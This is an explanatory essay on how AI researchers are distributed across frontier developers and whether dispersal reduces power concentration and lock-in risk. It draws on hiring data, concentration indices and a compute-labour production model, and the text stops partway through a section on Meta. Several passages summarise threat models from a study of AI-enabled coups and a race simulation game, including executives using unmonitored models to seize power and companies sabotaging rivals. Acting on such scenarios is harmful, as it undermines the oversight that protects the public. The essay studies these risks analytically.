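# Does the distribution of AI talent across organisations affect concentration of power and lock-in risk?

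## How the spread of researchers could bear on power and lock-in

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete for the small number of people who know how to improve those models. The distribution of AI talent is how these people are spread across employers. Most could work for one or two companies, or many organisations could each employ some of them.

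People who study the long-run politics of AI care about how talent is distributed because, if one developer pulled far enough ahead, its leaders might hold power that no rival or government could check. They might then use it to settle questions such as who rules, more or less permanently. Spreading the leading researchers across more organisations seems like a way to make that less likely, but whether it would work is disputed, and most of the evidence bears on only one part of the argument.

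### AI talent and frontier developers

AI talent here means the researchers and engineers who can advance the most capable models. They are a far smaller group than everyone with AI skills, but the large datasets mostly cover the broader group. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records and counted a job as AI-related if its title or description matched at least one term on a keyword list. On that count, the ten most central employers in the American network of AI job moves in 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, none of which trains leading models. Figures for the broader group can therefore change substantially without any change in who can build the next leading model.

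A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do. California's Senate Bill 53 instead defines it as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer must also, together with its affiliates, have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both of the bill's definitions appear in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed. The governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert by the law firm Goodwin.

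A legal threshold set at a fixed number of operations soon falls behind the frontier. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grew about 4.1-fold a year over fifteen years. At that pace, a training run that matched the frontier in one year would use about a seventeenth of the frontier's computing power two years later. The legal category will therefore come to include developers who are well behind, unless the legislature acts on the updates that the bill requires a state agency to recommend each year.

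### From an idea to a trained model

Suppose a researcher thinks of a way for a model to handle long documents with less computing power. Engineers write the code and train a few small models with the change and a few without it. If the change helps, they try it on larger models, because gains at small scale sometimes vanish at large scale. They also fit scaling laws, which predict how performance rises with the computing power used in training. The idea goes into pre-training, the long and expensive run that produces the general model, only after these steps. Staff then fine-tune the model for particular uses, partly by training it on people's judgements of its answers, and the model is tested before release.

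Researchers spend most of their working time on experiments that come before the final training run. The computing power a developer uses for these experiments is called research compute. Korinek and Vipra note that published cost estimates tend to cover only the final run, so they understate what an organisation spends to find a design that works.

A frontier model therefore needs four inputs.

- Researchers supply the ideas, the judgement about which experiments to run, and the engineering. Much of what they know is know-how, knowledge of what works that they carry with them and have never fully written down.
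- Compute, short for computing power, comes from specialised chips in data centres.
- Capital pays for the rest, and most of the bill arrives before a model earns anything. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained a single Google model, Gemini Ultra, in 2023, and spending on frontier runs had been roughly tripling every year.
- Data means the text, images and code on which a model trains. Some of it is public, but large technology companies also hold stores that they keep from competitors.

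Good engineers can save compute by making training more efficient, and compute attracts researchers, who need it to test their ideas. Korinek and Vipra report that employers use access to compute as a recruiting tool, and that skilled people gain from working alongside each other. Both forces pull talent towards developers that already have plenty of compute and researchers, and a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders.

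### Dominant advantage and lock-in

A lead is how far one developer's best model is ahead of its nearest rival's, usually measured in months. A dominant advantage is a lead so large that rivals and governments can no longer constrain the developer. Commercial success is a poor guide to whether a developer has such an advantage. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models powered products that took 69% of spending on generative AI, according to Korinek and Vipra, but OpenAI still answered to courts, regulators and investors. Korinek and Vipra expect market position to turn into political power only with systems that can do any cognitive work people can do.

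Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world becomes nearly impossible to reverse for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the duration at centuries, millennia or longer. Another LessWrong post, *What is lock-in*, collects competing definitions. One requires only that a property of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. A narrower one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, whose values never change. The choice of definition matters here because Riedel's almost automatically rules out lock-in in a world with several strong, independent developers, while under the broader one several developers could share power and still cause lock-in.

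### Concentration between developers and within one

Power over AI can be concentrated between developers, to the extent that few organisations hold the capability, or within a developer, to the extent that few people there control its models. This distinction comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state.

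Five hypothetical developers, A to E, employ 1,000 researchers in total. A employs 600 and owns half of all compute, while B, C, D and E each employ 100 and own an eighth. If only A continued training frontier models, concentration between developers would be complete, even if A let all its staff and customers use its best model. If instead all five kept pace with one another, but C's chief executive alone could use C's newest model without limits or monitoring, five organisations would still compete while one person controlled everything C could do. Moving researchers out of A would work against the monopoly in the first case but would do nothing to reduce the chief executive's control in the second.

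Forethought expects concentration to increase both across and within frontier AI projects. Rising costs, faster progress and government takeovers could reduce the number of projects. Within each project, managers will probably restrict access to models as they grow more dangerous, and executives could demand exemptions for themselves.

### The chain from dispersed researchers to a lower risk of lock-in

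The case for spreading talent rests on four steps:

1. If researchers work at many organisations, more organisations can build frontier models.
2. If more organisations can build them, leads stay small.
3. If leads stay small, nobody gains a dominant advantage.
4. If nobody gains a dominant advantage, lock-in is less likely.

Each step can fail, and for a different reason.

Researchers may spread out without creating new frontier developers, because the other inputs don't move with them. If 400 researchers leave A and 100 join each of the other four developers, all five employ 200. But A still owns half the compute, so each of its remaining researchers has four times as much as a researcher at B. If researchers cared only about compute per head, they would move back until A had 500 and the others had 125 each, in proportion to their compute. Something like this may already happen. In 2024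 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, alongside a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra think that the rising cost of staying at the frontier contributed to this deal and similar ones at two other start-ups.

Even if several developers can build frontier models, one may still pull away. The leading models were close in November 2024. On a public leaderboard where users compare the answers of two models, the top model had only a 55.3% chance of beating the runner-up and a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth. But the leaderboard ranks only released models, and developers use new models internally for months before release. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that could widen the gap. A developer with better internal models writes code and runs research faster, so it reaches the next model sooner. Its lead grows with each round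 as long as further progress does not become much harder.

A small lead may also be enough for dominance if progress is fast. If AI research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the present pace. Forethought makes the same point without the numbers, and adds that a leader could extend a temporary advantage by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. A government could also merge several close rivals into one project, and their small leads over each other would no longer matter.

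Lock-in might also happen without a dominant developer, for example if a few strong powers agreed to freeze an arrangement that suited them all. Forethought considers the risk of a coup much higher with a single frontier project, but still serious when several companies are about equally capable, because executives or officials inside any one of them could misuse their position.

A four-step argument can be more likely to fail than to hold even when each step is plausible. If each step had a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold with a probability of about 0.41. AI systems that do AI research could also break several steps at once, because they would make it matter less where human researchers work and would help a small lead grow.

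### Restraint and racing

Two further effects bypass the chain.

Researchers can restrain their employer by refusing a task, objecting in public or leaving. Forethought considers this check very important because leaders of every kind have needed other people to carry out their plans, and AI systems that replaced those people would remove it. The check comes from a developer's need for many people, so it can exist at a monopolist too. Spreading researchers across organisations might strengthen the check, since staff with other job offers risk less by objecting, but it might also weaken the check if the people most worried about a developer are the ones who leave it.

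More rivals can also mean more racing, with each developer cutting corners for fear that another will reach powerful AI first. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and technology companies and compete for researchers, compute and data. The company teams generally fell into a race, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, and the races often ended with a losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying it. This is weak evidence about real companies because it rests on the recollections of three facilitators. The game also sets up race-like conditions from the start, so it can show how a race might unfold but gives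 little indication of how likely one is.

### A first case for yes and for no

Recent history suggests, but does not prove, that people leaving a leading AI developer can help shrink its lead. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted sixteen developers with models better than the original GPT-4. Two of the top four had grown out of departures from OpenAI. Former employees who disliked its commercial direction founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board, started xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months. However, passing the original GPT-4 had become a fairly low bar by then, and Korinek and Vipra read xAI's rise as a sign of what an entrant can do if it is willing to spend enough.

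A sceptic can accept all of this and still answer no. xAI's success may have come from its money, in which case moving researchers without moving capital and compute would change little. Or dispersing researchers may create more rivals, as promised, but the added competition may be harmful. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of the same paper, observe that competitive pressure might push developers to release products sooner and invest less in safety research. A developer without close rivals could delay releases and might take more account of the harm from accidents and misuse. They do not conclude that monopoly is better, and would keep the market open to new entrants while regulating the makers of the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities.

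## Where AI researchers work and how concentrated they are

The chain begins with researchers working at many organisations, so it matters how widely they are spread today and whether that is changing. Both depend on who counts as a researcher and how one measures concentration. The example of the five hypothetical developers shows that two common measures can move in opposite directions after the same event.

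### Measuring concentration

A top share is the percentage of researchers employed by the largest organisation, or the largest few. If organisation A employs 600 of 1,000 researchers, its share is 60%. This is easy to understand, but A's share would be the same whether the other 400 worked for one rival or many.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally researchers are divided among organisations. It is 0 when all organisations have the same number and approaches 1 when one organisation among many has every researcher. For the five developers it is 0.40. If researchers left A for the other developers until each had 200, it would fall to 0. It would also be 0 if only two developers existed, with 500 researchers each, because the coefficient does not depend on how many organisations there are.

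The Herfindahl index does take account of it. To calculate it, square each organisation's percentage share and add up the squares:

- The original five developers score 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000.
- Five equal developers score 5 × 20² = 2,000.
- Two equal developers score 2 × 50² = 5,000.
- A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized organisations that would produce the same score. For the original five developers, that number is 2.5.

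Now suppose that 20 people leave A and found ten start-ups of two people each. The Herfindahl index falls from 4,000 to about 3,764 because A has shrunk. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.77 because there are now ten tiny organisations alongside the large ones. The Herfindahl index is the better guide here, since the new start-ups don't make A more dominant.

### AI hiring up to 2022

The most detailed measurements come from Li and colleagues, who used their employment records to trace moves between publicly listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move as an AI move if the job the person left matched one of 213 keywords, which cover robotics and hardware as well as machine learning.

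AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of hiring firms took in 55.8% of the people who made AI moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.602 to 0.785. For all other jobs, the top tenth's share stayed near 83% and the Gini coefficient near 0.885. AI hiring was therefore much less concentrated than other hiring in 2010 but almost as concentrated by 2022.

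Part of this increase could come from the start-up effect in the example above. Li and colleagues include a firm in a given year only if it hired at least one person from an AI job. If many banks and retailers began hiring one or two such people, the Gini coefficient would rise even if the largest employers' shares stayed the same, and the top tenth would contain more firms. A Herfindahl index would help to settle this, but they rely on Gini coefficients and top shares.

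Li and colleagues also examined whether firms that had already hired many AI workers went on to attract more. In their model, a firm that has hired *k* people attracts new ones at a rate proportional to *k*^α, where α is the attachment exponent. If α is 1, a firm with twice as many past hires gets twice as many new ones. If α is above 1, it gets more than twice as many, so larger firms grow faster in percentage terms. If α is below 1, smaller firms do.

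The exponent for AI jobs was 1.046 in the United States, 1.035 in Europe and 1.239 in Southeast Asia. For other jobs it was below 1 in all three, at 0.965, 0.960 and 0.972. If we treat the researchers at the five developers as their past hires, A has six times as many as B. With the American exponent for AI jobs, A would attract about 6.5 times as many new people as B and take 62% of all new hires, so its 60% share would slowly rise. With the American exponent for other jobs, A would take 58% and its share would slowly fall. A's share would change quickly only with the Southeast Asian exponent for AI jobs, which would give it 70% of new hires.

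These exponents don't prove that talent attracts talent, because Li and colleagues did not separately estimate how attractive each firm was to begin with. A company that always paid best would keep hiring the most people and produce an exponent above 1, even if nobody cared who their colleagues were.

### Turnover among the leading firms

Although AI hiring became more concentrated, the leading firms changed more often than in other labour markets. Li and colleagues ranked firms by PageRank, which gives a firm a higher score when it hires from other high-scoring firms, and called the top tenth in each market the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of core firms for AI jobs were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5% for other jobs. The gap was larger in Europe (66.9% against 91.0%) and larger still in Southeast Asia (32.0% against 79.8%). Firms outside the core were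 also about three times as likely to enter it in AI labour markets as in others.

Concentration can stay high despite high turnover, because it depends on the size of the largest shares, whoever holds them. If A and B swapped places every year, the Herfindahl index would stay at 4,000, but neither would lead for long. This makes lock-in somewhat less worrying, since a developer that expects to lose its best people has less time to entrench itself. It is much less reassuring if AI progress is fast, because one year in the lead may then be enough for a developer to do so.

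The turnover figures are also a poor measure of change among the very top firms. The American network contained 2,255 firms in 2022, so its core had more than 200 members. A firm near the cut-off could drop out because slightly fewer people joined it that year, and such chance effects matter more in AI, where there are fewer moves. Amazon and Alphabet, the two highest-ranked American firms in 2022, could have led in every year of the study without changing the 72.6% figure much.

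Investors seem to value firms more highly when they rise in this ranking. After a sharp rise, a firm's enterprise value (roughly the value of its shares plus its net debt) was about 10% higher than that of a similar firm that had not risen. The evidence for higher earnings was weaker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good prospects may attract both workers and investors, so the hiring may not have caused the increase in value.

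The study's main limitation for frontier AI is its incomplete coverage. It includes only listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so a researcher's move from Google to OpenAI does not appear in the network. The study also leaves out China and treats DeepMind as part of its parent company, Alphabet. It ends in 2022 because the records of job moves are patchier after that. Its list of keywords also cannot distinguish an engineer who maintains a bank's fraud detector from one who designs a frontier training run.

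### Frontier developers since 2022

Total headcounts at the newer developers have grown quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. By 30 September 2026 it had 5,300, according to its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to unnamed sources cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. In 2025 both still had far fewer employees than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025).

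Headcounts are a poor measure of the number of researchers, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI companies, warns that many OpenAI employees do the kind of support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) found that 16.6% of staff at six AI developers worked in recruiting and human resources, finance or legal roles. If Anthropic matched that average, almost 900 of its 5,300 employees would work in those roles, not counting sales or marketing staff.

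The first two columns of figures below come from an analysis that Zeki Data, a British data company, compiled from public information in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis, which covers 20,900 people at ten companies, all in research and advanced engineering roles. The last column gives the share of new employees who stayed for at least two years, and comes from SignalFire's 2025 report, as relayed by Dataconomy.

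| Developer | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Hires per departure | Two-year retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 | 78% |
| Meta | not given | 3 | 64% |

DeepMind's figure for hires per departure is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are for 2025. DeepMind's was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 and has since fallen. Its good retention figure is consistent with this decline because it describes people who joined before most of it. SignalFire (2025) published its report in May 2025, so anyone who had completed two years by then must have joined by about May 2023.

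DeepMind also lost its dominant position in its home region. According to Zeki, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% of them in 2025–26. That cut DeepMind's contribution to a Herfindahl index of those hires from 2,401 points to 346. Mistral AI, a French developer, and Anthropic gained most from the fall. Hiring in the region has almost certainly become less concentrated, unless Mistral or Anthropic now takes nearly half of all hires.

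In the year before August 2026, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to three of its closest competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Anthropic has done especially well from these exchanges. According to SignalFire's 2025 figures, reported by Fortune (2025), engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. If these are ratios of the number of people who moved, differences in company size explain some of the gap. For example, if a company with 5,000 engineers and one with 1,000 each lose 1% of their engineers to the other every year, 50 people move one way and 10 the other, a ratio of five to one, even though engineers at both are equally likely to switch.

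In the past year, DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and in systems that also handle images or sound, although Zeki counts a net loss. Zeki's reason is that these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and only 15.6% of those who joined. But DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it would have lost 19 of these specialists and hired 31. They still became a smaller share of DeepMind's staff.

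### The 2026 departures from Google

In June 2026 Google lost two of its most prominent researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led development of its Gemini models, left for OpenAI shortly after Google moved computing power away from one of his projects. John Jumper announced that he would join Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind, according to Lacsina's *The AI talent war just escalated* (2026). Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with him and later on Gemini, planned to follow him to Anthropic. The research engineer Arthur Conmy also planned to move there, according to Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*.

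Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist and one of Google's earliest employees, also left in August, with three colleagues, to found a new laboratory called Discovery Loop. The Week's *Google* (2026) observed that they seem to have left on good terms, since Alphabet invested in the laboratory. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, gave up its day-to-day running at the same time.

Current and former staff told Nolan that researchers were leaving because competitors offered more cash, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares ahead of a stock-market listing. They also said that morale had fallen and that some researchers disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini. Hassabis disputed that Google was losing the contest for researchers. According to The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals*, he said that Google had the deepest research bench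 of any AI developer and won its fair share of top talent. His claim is compatible with Zeki's count, in which DeepMind was still hiring more researchers than it lost.

These departures involve nine people, including Dean's three colleagues. That is about one in 2,300 of the researchers and engineers in Zeki's analysis, so their moves would barely affect any index based on headcount. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, which may exclude some of the most influential scientists. But employers compete hard for these few people, which shows that they don't consider all researchers interchangeable.

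A headcount could even identify the wrong leader. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 researchers in the five-developer example account for most of the progress, and that 16 work at B and four at A. By headcount, A leads with 60% and the Herfindahl index is 4,000. Among those 20, B leads with 80% and the index is 6,800. Nobody has a reliable list of the equivalent researchers at real developers, so this kind of concentration mostly can't be measured.

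The departures at least show that Google could not keep such people with money and prestige alone. But British law can delay a researcher's move to a rival. UK-based researchers often have long non-compete agreements, and Jumper will probably not start at Anthropic until 2027. A delay of months is meaningful because AI developers' leads over one another are also measured in months.

### Universities and China

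None of these company figures track universities. When a professor joins DeepMind, Zeki's count rises by one, but no figure records the university's loss. This matters because DeepMind long attracted academics by promising open-ended research. If researchers left hundreds of universities for five companies of similar size, a count restricted to companies could show concentration falling even as it rose across universities and companies together.

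SignalFire found that, compared with 2022 graduates, 2025 graduates of leading American computer science programmes were twice as likely to call themselves founders and 45% less likely to take a job at one of twelve large technology companies. Some of this shift is probably out of necessity, because those companies had cut their hiring of new graduates by about 65% since 2019. Few new graduates know how to train a frontier model, so the shift has little direct effect on the distribution of AI talent in the narrow sense.

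China has its own supply of researchers. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of 356 people who contributed to seven papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Of the 271 whose employers and universities it could identify, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The figure was 55.2% a year earlier, when the analysis covered five papers and 223 people. Among contributors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. The 80 people who had been at an American institution were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China.

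This company's example shows that an American developer could hire away many of its domestic rivals' researchers and still face a capable competitor whose staff mostly never entered the American job market. That makes a worldwide monopoly on talent harder to achieve, but it does little to prevent concentration within either country. One company's staff cannot show how the world's AI talent is divided between the two countries.

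### Whether concentration is rising

AI talent has probably become less concentrated among frontier developers since 2022, although AI hiring among listed companies had become more concentrated before then. DeepMind started with far more researchers than OpenAI or Anthropic, but both have since grown much faster. This is an inference from growth rates and hiring shares, because Zeki's published figures do not include each company's share of research staff.

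If developers keep growing at different rates, concentration could start to rise again. In an invented example, three developers have 80%, 15% and 5% of researchers, which gives a Herfindahl index of 6,650. They then grow at the yearly rates that Zeki found for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. After three years their shares are about 46%, 32% and 22%, and the index has fallen to about 3,610. After six years their shares are about 13%, 35% and 51%, and the index has risen to about 4,060, with the third developer now the largest. Such growth rates are unlikely to last for six years. But a period of falling concentration is still weak evidence that talent will stay dispersed, because once the fastest-growing developer becomes the largest, each researcher it hires from a smaller one raises concentration.

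Past predictions are also a reason for caution. Zeki Data once forecast that Google's concentration of talent would position it to dominate language models, but Zeki's 2026 figures show Google losing ground to newer rivals in the competition for researchers.

The recent dispersal also gives only limited support to the first step of the chain, in which more organisations become able to build frontier models. Most people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which already had the money and computing power to train large models, so their moves made the leading group more equal without enlarging it.

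## How far computing power can replace researchers

The researchers who left DeepMind might have achieved much less if they had joined companies with little computing power. How much less depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Conversely, a leading company that loses researchers might compensate by running more experiments.

### A formula for research progress

Economists study this kind of question with a production function, a formula that relates an organisation's output to the inputs it uses. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built one for AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research would soon run short of compute, but the formula works just as well for human researchers. In it, a developer's algorithms improve at this rate:

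θ × Q^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- Q is algorithm quality, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the gain since 2019 at a factor of 700 for one simple task, matching the performance of the early model GPT-2.
- K is research compute and L is labour.
- F combines K and L into a single quantity, research effort.
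- λ is the penalty for parallel work, and it is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research effort speeds up progress by 41% instead of 100%, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work.
- φ captures the effect of past progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the one before.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The part that matters most for the distribution of talent is F:

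F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a developer with few researchers can compensate by using more chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements. At σ = 0 they are perfect complements, like taxis and drivers. A firm with ten drivers and four taxis can put only four taxis on the road, even if it hires an eleventh driver.

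In AI research, computing power and researchers could plausibly substitute for each other, or progress could require both. Good researchers can save compute by choosing experiments carefully, but they still need to check their ideas on a large model.

### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Their data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assume that each company tries to do its research as cheaply as possible, so it uses more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff. σ measures the size of that response. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

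With compute measured in the ordinary way, as a number of operations, the estimate is 2.58. Compute and researchers would then be strong substitutes.

The second estimate counts experiments instead of operations. As frontier models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute, so the same chips allow fewer tests. Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by the compute used to train models, which gives the number of full-scale experiments a developer could run. They then multiply this by a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. On this measure, the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and near-frontier experiments perfect complements.

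The same spending pattern can suggest that compute and researchers are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on how compute is measured. Suppose the price of compute halves while frontier training runs become four times as large, so an experiment at frontier scale costs twice as much. Researchers' pay stays the same, and the developer spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If compute is measured in operations, its price fell and the developer bought enough extra to raise its total spending on compute, as happens with substitutes. If compute is measured in experiments, its price rose and the developer spent more because it could not do without them, as happens with complements. Something similar happened at the four developers, where compute became much cheaper relative to wages while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

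Whitfill and Wu don't settle on one version of their estimate. The version that uses raw compute has better data. But adjusting for the size of training runs changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

### How weak the data are

The biggest gap is that Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used one unit of research compute for every three units of training compute. This ratio comes from a single company in a single year. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI warns that it is not entirely clear what the two figures mean.

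Later evidence points to a very different ratio. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their spending when they listed on the stock market. The rest of the compute therefore cost about nine times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, seven times at Z.ai and three and a half times at MiniMax.

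Using the wrong ratio would distort the estimates only if the factor by which it was wrong changed over the decade, because the statistical method absorbs constant errors for each company. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it changed. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments, one of its two inputs, never changes. Whitfill and Wu concede that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation) is partly automatic.

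The other data also have problems. The headcounts include support staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. DeepMind accounts for 11 of the 27 firm-years.

Whitfill and Wu reran both estimates in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The second estimate did stay close to zero or below it, but the first varied more. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. A value of 0.89 would make the inputs mild complements.

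In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written a year later, Whitfill, Wu and seven other economists call the pair's findings on this point inconclusive and ask AI companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments, by type and over time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* also mentions plans for randomised trials, which could measure σ much more directly. Until then, the estimates can support little more than the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to research labour, which is what *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites them for.

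Even a precise σ would leave out the differences between researchers, because the formula treats every employee as equal.

### The five developers again

Although σ is very uncertain, the formula can still show how spreading talent would matter at different values of σ. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose A owns 60% of research compute instead of half, and B, C, D and E own 10% each. Researchers start with the same split as before, which now matches the split of compute. Compute and talent have equal weights, and both are measured as percentages of the total.

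At the start, A has six times as many researchers and six times as much compute as B, so its research effort is six times B's whatever the value of σ. If 400 researchers again leave A and spread evenly across its rivals, each developer employs 20% of the researchers but keeps the same compute as before.

| Elasticity of substitution | A's effort | Each rival's effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move, any value | 60 | 10 | 6 |
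| 2.58 | 37.9 | 14.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 34.6 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 0, with researchers plentiful | 60 | 10 | 6 |

The ratio falls furthest, to 2, when researchers cannot replace compute at all, because A's effort drops sharply. A has compute for 60 units of effort but staff for only 20, so two-thirds of its chips sit idle. The rivals gain nothing from their new staff, because each has twice as many researchers as its chips can support. Total effort across the five developers drops from 100 to 60. With an elasticity of 2.58, it drops only to about 97, because the rivals can use most of their new staff productively.

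The last row also assumes perfect complements, but using a given amount of compute now takes only a tenth as many researchers. A needs 6% of the researchers to use all its chips and each rival needs 1%. They all have more than enough researchers before and after the move, so it has no effect and A's effort stays at six times B's.

The effect of spreading talent therefore depends less on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers than on which of the two is scarce at each organisation. Spreading talent strengthens rivals if they have chips that their own staff cannot fully use. It slows the leader without helping rivals if the leader is short of researchers and its rivals are short of compute. It has no effect if every organisation is short of compute.

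The case in which only the leader slows down doesn't fit the argument that dispersed talent protects against lock-in. The first step of that argument is that dispersal lets more organisations build frontier models, and here it doesn't, yet A's lead still shrinks. That might satisfy someone who worries mainly about one developer's dominance, but the effect might not last. A would have idle chips and a strong incentive to offer its former researchers more money to return. It could also rent the chips out. Its 40 idle units would give each rival 10 more, exactly enough to employ every researcher, and all five developers would end up with an effort of 20.

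The result depends more on the weights than on σ, and equal weights were only a convenient assumption. With an elasticity of 1, the ratio after the move is 6^γ, where γ is the weight on compute. The ratio is 1.2 if γ is 0.1 and 5.0 if γ is 0.9. At this elasticity, a developer that minimises its costs would spend a share γ of its research budget on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds, the ratio would be about 3.3. Spreading researchers evenly would still bring the developers much closer together, but A would remain well ahead.

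### From research effort to months of lead

The length of A's lead depends on how fast research efforts grow, as well as on the ratio between them. Suppose that every developer triples its compute and staff each year, roughly in line with the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues report, and that no developer learns from another. Each rival then repeats A's history after a delay, which in the long run is the time the rival takes to grow from its present effort to A's. A sixfold gap gives a delay of about 20 months, a 2.6-fold gap about 10 months, and a twofold gap about 8 months.

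The penalty for parallel work doesn't change this result, because it slows A and its rivals alike, but it does reduce how much better A's algorithms are at any given moment. With a λ of 0.5, six times the effort produces improvements only about 2.4 times as fast from the same starting point.

Under these assumptions, an even spread of talent would roughly halve A's lead in algorithms. Real developers do learn from each other, which should shorten their leads. They also differ in how much compute they put into the final training run, which would keep A's lead in finished models larger than its lead in algorithms.

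### Meta before and after its hiring drive

If a struggling developer has enough chips but lacks researchers, hiring them should help. Meta is the closest case to a test of this. It owned an enormous stock of chips in 2025, but its models that year "fell flat in Silicon Valley" (Griffin 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded with an expensive hiring campaign. He recruited Alexandr Wang to run a new AI unit as part of a $14 billion investment in Wang's company, Scale AI.

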